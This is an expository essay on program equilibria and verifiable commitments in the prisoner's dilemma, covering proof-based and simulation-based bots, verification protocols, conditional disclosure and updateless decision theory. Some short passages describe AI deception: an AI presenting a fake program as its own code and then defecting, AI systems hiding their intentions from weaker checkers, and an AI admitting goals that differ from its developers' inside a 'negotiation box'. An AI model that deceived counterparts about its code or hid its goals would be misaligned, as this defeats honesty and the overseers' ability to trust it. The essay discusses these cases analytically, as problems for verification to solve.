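FairBot has one habit that Barasz and colleagues want to cure. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 3 when it could have had 5. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- The opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that defects against everyone.

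CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests. Like FairBot, PrudentBot never cooperates with a defector.

The second test needs an extra axiom, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot can only prove that FairBot defects by assuming consistency, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. Without the extra axiom, two PrudentBots could no longer cooperate.

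Researchers disagree about whether it is right to exploit CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. LaVictoire and colleagues compare it to a cold virus. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and spread it, and the virus could mutate into something nastier but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. Oesterheld is less sure that a program should defect against CooperateBot. He told Filan that a clever opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot and other programs, some of which cooperate only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. A player who expects this has a reason to cooperate with CooperateBot. The virus example is convincing for opponents that nobody designed, but a strategist who submits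 CooperateBot may have a reason for choosing it.

### Grounded simulation

A more practical drawback of proof is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Running the network is much easier, so they return to simulation.

Oesterheld had already proposed a simple way to stop the endless regress in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. He likens this to *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

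Suppose Tanya and Cinque both submit this program with the same ε. Tanya's program usually runs Cinque's, which usually runs hers, but at each step the chain has a chance ε of ending. The chain reaches *n* simulations with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 if ε is one tenth. The program at the end of the chain cooperates and every program before it copies that, so Tanya and Cinque always cooperate and get 3 each.

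A small ε requires a lot of simulation, but a large one makes the program easier to exploit. If Cinque submits DefectBot, Tanya's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies his defection. His average payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε, which is no more than 3 as long as ε is at most one half.

That limit is too loose, because Cinque can also submit a program that defects only some of the time. Suppose it defects with probability *d* when it faces Tanya's program. Her simulation makes its own random draws, so it may show cooperation when his actual program defects. Her program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the simulated move, so it cooperates with probability *c* = 1 − (1 − ε)*d*.

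When Cinque defects, he gets 5*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + 4*c*, on average. When he cooperates, he gets 3*c*. His overall payoff is

*d*(1 + 4*c*) + (1 − *d*)3*c* = 3*c* + *d* + *cd*.

Substituting for *c* turns this into

3 + (3ε − 1)*d* − (1 − ε)*d*².

If he never defects, *d* is zero and he gets 3. When *d* is small, the squared term is negligible, so a little defection gets him more than 3 whenever 3ε − 1 is positive. If ε is at most 1/3, no value of *d* gets him more than 3. The largest ε that deters every deviation is therefore 1/3.

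When Cinque raises *d* slightly, he gains 2 each time he defects against a cooperator. But his simulated self also defects more often, and Tanya's program copies each of those defections with probability 1 − ε. He loses 3 each time it does. The gain is no greater than the loss if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which again gives ε ≤ 1/3. If ε were 0.4, DefectBot would earn 2.6, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but a program that defected one time in six would earn about 3.02.

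Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 in the 2022 note because he uses a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Defection then yields 1 more than cooperation whatever the other player does, and defecting at random is no more tempting than defecting outright.

A grounded program doesn't need a proof, but unlike FairBot, it will sometimes cooperate with a defector. With ε at one tenth, Tanya gets 0.9 on average against DefectBot, a little less than the 1 she would get by defecting.

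The same note also covers players who choose different methods. If Tanya submits a grounded program and Cinque submits FairBot, they still cooperate. Her program cooperates if his does, and his cooperates if it can prove that hers will, so Löb's theorem applies again. PrudentBot needs a small change, because a grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and would fail PrudentBot's second test. The test can instead require a proof that the opponent *usually* defects against DefectBot, meaning with a probability at or above some threshold no higher than 1 − ε. With this change, all the programs described above that use proof or simulation cooperate with one another, but the program that compares texts cooperates with none of them.

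| Program | Against its own copy with an extra space | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text only | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Grounded simulation | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |

### How far simulation can go

Oesterheld's program works in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but has trouble with more players. A program that simulates two opponents starts two new chains of simulations, each of which can split again. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below one half, the process may never end. When ε is one tenth, the probability that it halts is at most one in nine.

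In their solution, each program starts by randomly choosing how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. It then simulates the other programs in the earlier rounds by controlling the random numbers they receive. Each simulated program has fewer rounds behind it than the program that runs it, so the process must stop. A program can now use the whole imaginary history, whereas Oesterheld's original used only the last move.

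How much this achieves depends on whether the programs share a source of randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove that with shared randomness, simulation can support any achievable set of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. If each program has its own private randomness, simulation can't support some of these outcomes.

They illustrate the gap with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if at least two do, everyone gets 9. The first pirate can be sure of 14 by defecting unless both of the others hire lawyers, so those two have to punish together.

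With shared randomness, all the programs are in the same round and have access to the same history, so this is possible. With private randomness, they may be in different rounds. The first pirate can then submit a program that defects only in late rounds, which another pirate's program will detect only if it has drawn an even later round. To deter this, the second pirate's program has to draw later rounds often enough. But the second pirate can then defect in the same way, so the first pirate's program has to draw even later rounds. This continues without end, so no way of drawing the rounds can meet the requirement. Cooper and colleagues conclude that programs that rely only on simulation can't secure full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. Programs that compare texts are brittle, but they can secure it because they don't have to catch a deviation in a simulation.

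Even with two players, one simulation may not be enough. In another of their examples, a sender has $3 and can keep it or pass it on. If the sender passes it on, it doubles to $6, and the receiver can either keep everything or return $4. Suppose the receiver submits a program that keeps everything with probability *g*, and the sender's program simulates it once and passes on the money if the simulation returns $4. The receiver then gets (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*) on average. If *g* is one quarter, this is $2.25, which is more than the $2 the receiver would get by always returning $4.

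Cooper and colleagues have the sender's program run the receiver's twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and pass on the money only if both simulations are fair. If the receiver is greedy with probability *g*, its average falls to (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*), which never exceeds $2. Being greedy a quarter of the time now brings only about $1.69. The second simulation causes no regress here, because the receiver can submit a program that is always fair and runs no simulations.

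## What must the check establish, and can it be done without exposing anyone?

In a program game, the rules guarantee that each player sees the other's real program. Elsewhere, Tanya may have only Cinque's word that the text he has given her is the program that will act for him. Before she relies on it, the check has to establish four things:

- The rule Cinque has shown her is the one that will run.
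- It governs the choice they are about to make.
- He can't change it after the check.
- Each of them knows that the other's check has succeeded too.

### Whose program is it?

In *Proof of Collusion*, a contributor called Nisan imagines an AI that writes a program which cooperates if and only if its opponent does. The AI presents this program as its own source code, the opponent cooperates, and the AI defects. The opponent could prove any number of theorems about the program without discovering the trick, because the theorems would all be true and the AI lied only about which program was in control.

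Nisan's remedy combines several kinds of evidence about the hardware, including secure enclaves (sealed parts of a chip that can certify what code they are running) and audits of the factories that make the chips. The audits are needed because a certificate is reliable only if the chip that issues it is. Tim Freeman proposed a more physical method for AI systems. While the other AI watches, one AI builds a new machine, loads the agreed program onto it, hands over everything it controls to the new machine and shuts down, so the old agent has no means left to defect.

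Even a genuine program may not cover everything that matters. Cinque's program could be cooperative and impossible to alter, and he could still have posted a written confession the day before. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises this problem for AI systems that rebuild themselves to be easy to inspect, since making sure they hadn't secretly changed something in their surroundings first would take substantial resources. Tanya also needs to know that Cinque has made a commitment here, not only that he always keeps his commitments.

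The timing of the check matters because the game is played only once. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026) studies commitments that others can verify after the event. Checking afterwards may be enough if a court or a future partner can punish a breach, but otherwise Tanya would learn that Cinque had cheated only after she got 0.

She doesn't need to know everything about his commitment, however. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, argues that a game in which both players observe each other's exact strategies before acting is logically impossible. To see why, suppose that each player has ten strategies. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways to answer the other player's ten strategies with cooperation or defection. Each of these would itself be a strategy, so ten can't be the full number, and adding more only widens the gap. (Programs that read each other's code avoid the problem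 because most of the possible responses can't be written as programs.)

Wärneryd's players instead observe which *class* the other's strategy belongs to, and there are fewer classes than strategies. He shows that in any finite two-player game, this is enough to support payoffs arbitrarily close to any achievable pair that gives both players at least what they could secure for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tanya might learn only whether Cinque's commitment is in the class that cooperates with hers.

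### Proof with and without consent

A perfectly reliable proof can still give one side an unfair advantage. The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed this out in 2009, in an online discussion of Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In one of the book's examples, two parachutists land far apart in the mountains and have to find each other. If one has a radio that can only send, that person can announce a position and wait, and the other has to do all the walking.

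Dai saw a parallel with programs. Suppose Cinque can prove what his program is, and Tanya can't credibly deny having received the proof. He can then write a program that cooperates with probability *y* if she binds herself to cooperate, and defects if she doesn't. She gets 3*y* by accepting and 1 by refusing, so she gains by accepting if *y* is above one third. If she accepts, he gets 3*y* + 5(1 − *y*), or 5 − 2*y*. By setting *y* just above one third, he can get almost 4.33 and leave her with barely more than 1.

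Dai called this kind of proof *unilateral*. He modelled it as a trustworthy device that takes a text from Cinque and passes it to Tanya, along with a 1 if the text is Cinque's real program and a 0 if it isn't. In a *consensual* proof, Cinque and Tanya each give the device a text. It sends them both a 1 if both texts match Cinque's real program, and a 0 otherwise.

With a consensual proof, Tanya can submit the text of a program that treats both players equally. If Cinque is running the greedy program, the device returns 0, she defects, and he gets no more than 1. He would get 3 by running the equal program, so he has a reason to switch.

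But this protects Tanya only if she is willing to withhold her consent. Cinque could tell her the text of his greedy program and invite her to submit it too. If she did, the device would confirm it and she would again be choosing between slightly more than 1 and exactly 1. She is safe only if Cinque expects her to turn down unfair programs even when accepting would give her more. Yudkowsky similarly argued in the discussion that the scheme fails if most AIs are known to refuse unfair agreements even when refusing leaves them worse off. If neither side is sure what the other would refuse, both may race to commit first.

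### When one side misses the result

The discussion was about a program called Freaky Fairness. *Freaky unfairness* describes it as treating exact copies of itself as friends and everyone else as enemies, so in the prisoner's dilemma it would act like the program that compares texts. Another participant objected that even with a consensual proof, one party could cheat by being "out of town" when the 1 arrived.

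For example, suppose Cinque plants a bug in the tournament software that garbles every text sent to his program. He then submits an ordinary copy of Freaky Fairness. Tanya's program recognises the copy and cooperates. His program receives a garbled text, classifies hers as an enemy and defects, so he gets 5 and she gets 0. Cinque has told the truth about his program and hasn't changed it. The deal fails because only Tanya's program registers that the check has succeeded.

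Dai suggested that Tanya's program could ask Cinque's program whether it regarded hers as an enemy. Tanya would know from the code that Cinque's program couldn't lie. The reply was that Cinque would then have a reason to be out of town for the next message, and so on.

This is a version of the *two generals problem*. Two generals want to attack together, because either would lose by attacking alone, but the enemy may catch their messengers. General A sends a time for the attack. He won't attack unless he knows B has received the message, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B won't attack unless she knows the acknowledgement has arrived.

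According to the University of Groningen's *The Byzantine Generals problem*, Yemini and Cohen proved by induction that the generals will never attack, however many messages get through. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough for them to attack, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender attacks either way. The recipient must then attack either way too, or the sender might attack alone. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

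The generals need *common knowledge* of the plan, meaning that both must know it, both must know that both know it, and so on without end. *review common knowledge part 2* explains that a general knows only what is true in every scenario that fits his observations. For the general who sent the latest message, those scenarios always include one in which the message never arrived.

Common knowledge is easier to get when messages arrive on a reliable schedule. *review common knowledge part 3* explains a 1990 proof by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses that a coordinated attack is impossible in an asynchronous system, where a message may take any length of time, but possible in a synchronous one. If Tanya and Cinque are in the same room when a clerk reads out the result, neither can miss it.

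Dai proposed a protocol for programs that have no such room. They communicate over a secure channel, which either player can cut at any time but neither can read or tamper with. It works as follows:

1. Tanya's program starts by sending a random bit, 0 or 1.
2. Each program answers every bit it receives with another bit.
3. Neither program may send more than one 1 beyond the number it has received, so their counts stay close together.
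4. A program that receives *N* 1s before a time limit treats the other as a cooperator. Otherwise, it treats the other as a defector.

To get 5, Cinque has to cut the channel after Tanya's program has received its last required 1 but before his own has. He can't read the bits, and because they are random, he can't infer from the number of messages sent how many were 1s. If he cuts the channel too early, both programs defect and he gets 1 instead of 3. If he cuts it when only his own program has received all its required 1s, he gets 0.

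Dai noted that the chance of guessing the right moment goes to zero as *N* grows. The dangerous interval lasts only a few messages, while the uncertainty about when it will come grows roughly with the square root of *N*. Making *N* four times as large therefore roughly halves the chance of guessing correctly. This doesn't contradict the proof about the generals, because a small chance of a mismatch always remains.

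### How accurate does the check have to be?

Checks can also be wrong. Suppose some players are cheats, who sign the contract but will defect if it activates. When an honest signer meets a cheat, the pair passes the check with probability *p*. When two honest signers meet, the check wrongly rejects them with probability *f*. Any pair that fails plays the ordinary dilemma, and both players get 1.

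If Tanya expects Cinque to be honest, signing honestly gives her a probability 1 − *f* of getting 3 instead of 1. Cheating gives her a probability *p* of getting 5 instead of 1. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if

(1 − *f*)(3 − 1) ≥ *p*(5 − 1), or *p* ≤ (1 − *f*)/2.

If the check never rejects an honest pair, it can miss up to half of all cheats and still deter cheating. If it rejects one honest pair in ten, it can miss at most 45%, because false alarms reduce the reward for honesty.

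Now suppose that a share *x* of the signers are cheats anyway. An honest signer gets 3 − 2*f* on average against another honest signer and 1 − *p* against a cheat. Signing honestly beats staying out, which is worth 1, if

2(1 − *f*)(1 − *x*) > *px*, or *x* < 2(1 − *f*) / (2(1 − *f*) + *p*).

With *f* at 10% and *p* at 45%, an honest person should sign as long as fewer than 80% of the signers are cheats. With no check (*p* = 1 and *f* = 0), the limit would be two thirds, which matches the earlier case in which Cinque couldn't see Tanya's device and needed more than a one-third chance that she had it. The check raises this limit only slightly and helps mainly by making cheating less attractive.

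But honest signing can have a higher average payoff than staying out and still a lower one than cheating. Two cheats who meet get 1 each, so a cheat's average payoff is 1 + 4*p*(1 − *x*). If half the signers are cheats and the check is as above, a cheat gets 1.9 and an honest signer about 1.68. Honesty would be the better choice in this population only if the check missed no more than 36% of cheats. A check that is accurate enough to keep an honest group honest may therefore be too weak to discourage cheating where it is already common.

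A cheat who fails the check gets 1, the same as for staying out. Making players forfeit a deposit when they fail would discourage cheats, but honest players would lose theirs to false alarms. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, whereas a clever cheat will look for the check's weakest spot. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that if some AI systems are more capable than others, or merely have different blind spots, hiding intentions may become a workable strategy.

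### Escrow, arbitrators and delegates

Tying a commitment to money is one way to avoid judging intentions. The Ethereum Blog's *p epsilon attack* (2015) mentions several ways to make a promise of payment credible: a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, the promiser's reputation, or an escrow provider people already trust.

The promise in its example is a bribe. A voting system pays everyone who votes with the majority an amount *P* and pays the rest nothing. An attacker who wants option 1 to win promises to pay anyone who votes for it slightly more than *P*, but only if it loses. Each voter then does better by voting for option 1 whatever the others do, so option 1 wins and the attacker pays nothing.

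The attacker's promise depends on a vote count that everyone can see. In the prisoner's dilemma, an escrow provider would also have to find out whether Tanya and Cinque had cooperated, and both would have to trust the provider with their deposits.

Another option is a more capable judge. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers an arbitrator that several AI systems build together, with far more computing power than any of them, to assess whether they mean what they say. It isn't clear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. People still mostly can't work out the behaviour of the nematode worm *C. elegans* from a map of the connections between its neurons, though it has only 302 of them. A reader replied that the comparison may be unfair because the map may not include the strengths of the connections. The arbitrator could also cost too much. On the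 payoffs used here, a successful contract raises the players' combined payoff from 2 to 6, so the arbitrator is worth at most 4 to them together.

An easier alternative is to use trust that already exists. If Tanya and Cinque don't know each other but both trust Rosa, she can vouch for each to the other. Longer chains of trust are less reliable. If each link is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three links in a chain will be right only about 73% of the time. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies on personal trust for promises that humans make to AI systems, which courts might not enforce. The AI would name people whom it trusts to keep their word, so the promise would be only as reliable as those few people.

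Tanya and Cinque can also delegate the decision to small, readable programs. This would let them cooperate by proof even though people can't read one another's minds well enough to prove how they will act. If each submits a FairBot and they let the programs' output decide their moves, the proofs only have to be about the programs. Neither player needs to understand the other, or even to know why FairBot works. If the programs don't produce an agreement, the players are back where they would have been without them.

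Someone still has to build the arena, which must run the players' programs, show each program the other's true code and enforce the results. Two people locked in a room without a computer or a referee can't get the same guarantee just by knowing the theory. Delegation therefore replaces trust in Cinque's character with trust in the arena. This is an improvement if experts can inspect the arena once and thousands of strangers can then use it.

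*Lean-Verified Handshake*, by Ondras, makes this remaining trust explicit. It presents a wrapper through which AI agents bind themselves to cooperate or defect, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In stag hunts, binding oneself to cooperate is weakly dominant under this arrangement. The proofs assume that the component reporting the agents' commitments is truthful. Ondras states this assumption as a formal condition and gives an example of a component that doesn't meet it. Lean can check what follows from a truthful report, but whoever runs the system still has to make sure the reports are true.

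### Checking without revealing secrets

Inspection can also reveal things that the other side could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The first country offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army or a weak one, and the second accepts or fights.

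The second country also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the right place, but it would lose more by attacking the wrong one. Because the two places are equally likely, it attacks neither. But inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover where the weak point is.

This can lead to war. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the second country wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The second country will insist on a share of at least 0.6 if its army is strong and at least 0.2 if it is weak. If the first country thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the army is strong, it does better to offer 0.2, which brings it 0.65 on average, than to offer 0.6 and keep 0.4.

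A strong second country rejects the offer of 0.2 and fights, for an average payoff of 0.6, while the first country gets 0.2. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the first country would then offer only 0.6 and could also attack the weak point, so the second country keeps the inspectors out. Both countries would have preferred a peaceful split of 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second.

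DiGiovanni and Clifton solve the problem by making disclosure conditional too. Each player's device has one rule for acting and another for disclosing private information, and both rules depend on the other player's device. The second country can commit to admit inspectors only if the first has committed to offer 0.7 to a strong opponent and leave the weak point alone. Disclosure is verifiable, so a weak country can't pose as a strong one.

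They prove that such devices can support any achievable payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as they could get while the others were punishing them. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without making another worse off. In the equilibrium they construct, players whose devices match disclose their information and carry out the agreed actions. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player and share information only among themselves. They have to withhold it from the punished player because the punishment may work only if that player is uncertain about it.

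In 2013, Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem for players who can't verify one another's private information. Her equilibria must give no player a reason to lie about that information, which rules out some efficient outcomes. Conditional disclosure removes this requirement.

Devices that cooperate only with an exact match are as brittle as programs that compare texts, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's simulation method. Their program checks whether the others disclose and cooperate when they face it. Like Oesterheld's, it has a small probability ε of going ahead without completing the check. A shared source of randomness makes all the copies do this together.

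Because of these shortcuts, the guarantee is only approximate. If the highest payoff in the game is *u*, no player can gain more than *u*((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1) by switching to another program. With a highest payoff of 5 and an ε of 1%, this limit is about 0.1. The program may also sometimes disclose its secrets to a cheat.

A more basic difficulty is that a program's code may itself contain the secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for a player's strategy separate from the code that holds private information, so that the player can show the first without the second. Alternatively, AI systems could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the resulting actions and any information that the commitments allowed them to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

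*Agenda* proposes a similar "negotiation box" for deals between AI developers and a system that may not share their goals. To get a deal, the system might have to admit that its goals differ, and the developers might have to describe their security measures. Without the box, either side could leave the negotiation and use what it had learned.

A box of this kind makes no strategic decisions, but both sides have to trust its construction and understand what they find inside. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that independently trained neural networks may be unable to recognise each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate in advance. They describe their result as an ideal standard, because it requires more transparency and a greater ability to commit conditionally than today's institutions or AI systems have.

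## Why would an agent keep its side once the check is over?

Suppose nothing binds the players between the check and their choices. Tanya and Cinque sign, a checker examines them both, and the contract activates. Each then goes into a separate room and chooses freely, and nobody will ever punish the choice.

### Reasoning backward from activation

We can work out what the players will do by starting with the last step. Suppose Tanya is *updateful*, meaning that she chooses the best action afresh given everything she has learned. Suppose also that she considers only the effects of her action. She has learned that the contract activated, so she expects Cinque to cooperate. Cooperating would get her 3 and defecting would get her 5, so she defects. If Cinque reasons the same way, both get 1.

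If a checker only counts signatures, it will find two, and the contract will activate but achieve nothing. A competent checker will foresee that the signers would defect after activation and refuse to pass them, so the contract will never activate and both players will again get 1.

David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. One farmer's corn is ripe today and a neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer who gets help today will have no reason to return it tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Letting the players move in turn therefore doesn't remove the dilemma. It would work in a stag hunt, because a hunter whose partner has already gone after the stag wants to do the same.

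Showing one's intentions doesn't help by itself either. The Encyclopedia asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out even a visible intention when the player would do better by ignoring it.

### Fines and locks

One remedy is an outside penalty. A fine of more than 2 is enough if a court catches every breach, but it must exceed 4 if the court catches half of them and 20 if it catches one in ten.

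Hobbes's sovereign works this way. According to *Assuring Cooperation*, Gauthier thought such external solutions inadequate because they show only that it is rational to create conditions in which fear makes people behave as though they were moral. He wanted to show that keeping the agreement is rational in itself. Fines are also limited in practice, because someone has to observe the breach and be able to collect.

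Another remedy is to lock the decision into a program, which leaves Tanya with nothing to decide after activation. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that one lesson of the prisoner's dilemma may be that transparent agents do better with irrevocable "action protocols" than by always following the intentions they form when they act. An updateful Tanya would use such a lock if someone offered it before the check, because she would expect 3 with it and 1 without it. But she must have the lock by then, and she can't undo it if she later finds that she misread the contract.

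The remaining remedy leaves her free to defect and charges her nothing for it. It changes how she chooses.

### Choosing a policy

In 2009, Wei Dai proposed a way of making decisions that came to be called *updateless decision theory*. He pictured an agent as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. An updateful agent uses the input to work out which situation it is in, then picks the best action for that situation. Dai's agent still considers all the situations it started with, each with its original weight. For each possible output, it works out how all of them would turn out if its program gave that output to this input, and it returns the output with the highest expected value.

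This matters when someone predicts the agent. If the predictor correctly works out what the program will return, the agent's choice of output also determines the prediction. In later versions of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, covering every input it might receive.

Dai's first example is a game called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. For an agent that starts with $100, a policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, or $5,050 on average, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An updateless agent therefore pays even when it has seen the coin land heads and knows it will get nothing in return, while an updateful agent keeps the $100.

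An updateless agent still uses evidence, despite its name. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that holds five red and five white, and the agent has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. The best policy is to give the share of red balls among those left. The agent says one half before the first draw and four ninths if the first ball was red, as someone who updated on the evidence would. What the agent sees determines which part of its policy applies, but doesn't lead it to choose its policy again.

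Tanya has two situations to plan for, since the contract may activate or lapse, and this gives her four policies. Suppose that she and Cinque have both signed, and that the checker can read their policies and activates the contract only if both would then cooperate. Cinque defects if it lapses. Her payoffs depend on whether he would keep the contract:

| Tanya's policy | Cinque would keep the contract | Cinque would break it |
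|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if the contract activates, otherwise defect | 3 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Defect if the contract activates, otherwise cooperate | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the top row is never worse than any of the others, and it beats each of them in at least one column. If Tanya thinks Cinque would keep the contract with probability *q*, the policy is worth 1 + 2*q* to her, the same as signing was worth when nobody could break a commitment. Always cooperating is worth only 3*q*, and it would tempt Cinque to stay out of the contract and defect.

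The 5 that tempts an updateful Tanya is not in the table. To get it, she would have to defect after activation, and the checker never activates a contract with someone whose policy is to do that. An updateless Tanya chooses from the table and sticks to her choice after activation.

Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the same online discussions as Dai, gave a recipe for choosing this way. An agent that knows some fact should set it aside, decide what to do if it is true and what to do if it is false, and only then recall which it is. Tanya would decide to cooperate if the contract has activated and to defect if it hasn't, and then recall that it has.

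Hume's farmers could use the same remedy if the neighbour could read the policy of the farmer whose corn ripens first. A policy of returning help would earn that farmer 3, because the neighbour would then do better by helping. Never helping would earn the farmer 1. Always helping would earn 0, because the neighbour could stay at home today and still get help tomorrow.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure, but with only one person's choice at stake. In the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entirely selfish driver who is very good at reading faces finds a traveller dying of thirst in the desert. He offers a lift to town for $100, which the traveller would withdraw from a cash machine there. The traveller would love to say yes and mean it, but an updateful traveller would have no reason to pay once in town. The driver sees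 this in the traveller's face and leaves.

*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, on the explanatory site Arbital, sets the price at $1,000 and explains that the traveller dies under both of the standard theories of rational choice. In *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an action by what it would cause, and nothing the traveller does in town can cause a return to the desert. In *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action by what it would be evidence of, and paying gives no further evidence of rescue to a traveller who can already see the town.

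An updateless traveller pays. Suppose he values staying alive at $1,000,000. If the driver never misreads a face, the policy of paying is worth $999,000 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the driver is right with probability *a*, paying is worth 999,000*a* and refusing is worth 1,000,000(1 − *a*), so paying is better as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time.

In the contract, the checker takes the driver's place, and cooperating after activation corresponds to paying in town. Each agent is already assured of what it wanted by the time it has to make its sacrifice. The traveller who pays is alive, and the signer who cooperates gets 3 instead of 1, so neither case is as strange as counterfactual mugging, where the agent that pays gets nothing for it.

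### A new policy is not a new preference

Nesov disagreed that an updateless Tanya has simply talked herself into wanting to cooperate. He did so in an exchange about an offer in which someone will give Tanya $100 tomorrow if she accepts it, and $10,000 today if she makes a good-faith effort to prevent herself from accepting the $100.

The person who devised the offer saw it as paying an agent to adopt preferences today that conflict with the ones she will have tomorrow. This person argued that if the agent fails to adopt them, she should take the $100 under any reasonable decision theory. Coordination problems supposedly work in much the same way, rewarding people for preferences they won't hold later.

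Nesov replied that tomorrow she can ask which policy is best for both days together and then follow it. This requires neither new preferences nor a constraint on her future self. She has chosen an algorithm, which is a broader kind of choice than choosing an action. Instead of choosing "cooperate", she can choose to follow a procedure that works out what to do. Such procedures can reason about one another, which makes coordination possible. Nesov gave assurance contracts as an example where people set this up explicitly.

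The best policy for the two days depends on what the payer can detect. If good faith requires that Tanya really is going to refuse the $100, planning to take it loses her the $10,000, so refusing is the better policy. But if the payer checks only her effort, such as an instruction to her bank to block the payment, she does best to give the instruction and keep the $100 if the bank forgets, which leaves her with $10,100. The updateless answer is the same as Nesov's in the first case and his opponent's in the second.

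A change in Tanya's policy differs from a change in her values because it leaves her payoffs the same. If she came to value keeping her word at more than 2 units of payoff, she would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What updatelessness does not supply

An updateless Tanya can have a good reason to keep a contract, but telling Cinque that she is updateless proves no more than a promise to cooperate would. As Dai pointed out to Nesov, an agent benefits if others believe it decides this way when it doesn't. If the claim alone activated the contract, a liar would get 5 and an honest agent 3.

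Even proof that Tanya is updateless wouldn't show what she will do here. As Nesov himself pointed out, an updateless agent commits itself in a given situation only if doing so makes things better for it, and in the case of cooperation, that requires the other side to be able to tell whether it has committed. He added that one may know *less* about what such an agent will do, because it has more options.

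Suppose Cinque can't learn anything about Tanya's policy and his choice doesn't depend on it. Tanya then gets more by defecting, whatever he does, so she defects even if she is updateless.

Tanya may also cheat if the check is unreliable. Suppose it gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time, for honest pairs and cheats alike. If Cinque is honest, keeping the contract is then worth 2.2 to Tanya and cheating is worth 2.6, so cheating is the best policy given her starting beliefs. Keeping the contract is better only if the error rate is below one third. The desert driver needed much less accuracy because the fare was tiny compared with the value of the lift.

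An agent's starting beliefs can also matter. If it thinks others will give in to a tough demand, its policy may be to reject equal contracts and hold out for more than 3, which is how commitment races begin. The checker therefore has to verify the particular policy that will govern this choice, not just a general description of how Tanya makes decisions.

### Constrained maximization and resolute choice

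Philosophers were working on whether it is rational to keep an agreement well before 2009. Gauthier's answer in *Morals by Agreement* was constrained maximization. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with people who are similarly disposed, because having it brings the highest payoff one can get in practice. Second, once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

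In the second step, Gauthier evaluates the intention before the action. An intention is rational if *forming it* has the best results, and an action is rational if such an intention calls for it. The ordinary view starts with the action, which is rational if it has the best results, and treats an intention as rational if it is an intention to perform such an action. Similarly to Gauthier, an updateless agent judges its policy first and then its actions.

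Gauthier's people need only be "translucent", meaning that others usually see how they are disposed but sometimes make mistakes, much like a fallible check. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still found it defective. He concluded that it may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. That is a serious restriction, because Cinque is choosing a disposition too. If he and everyone else remain ordinary maximizers, Tanya gains nothing by constraining herself, just as she gains nothing by being the only one to sign.

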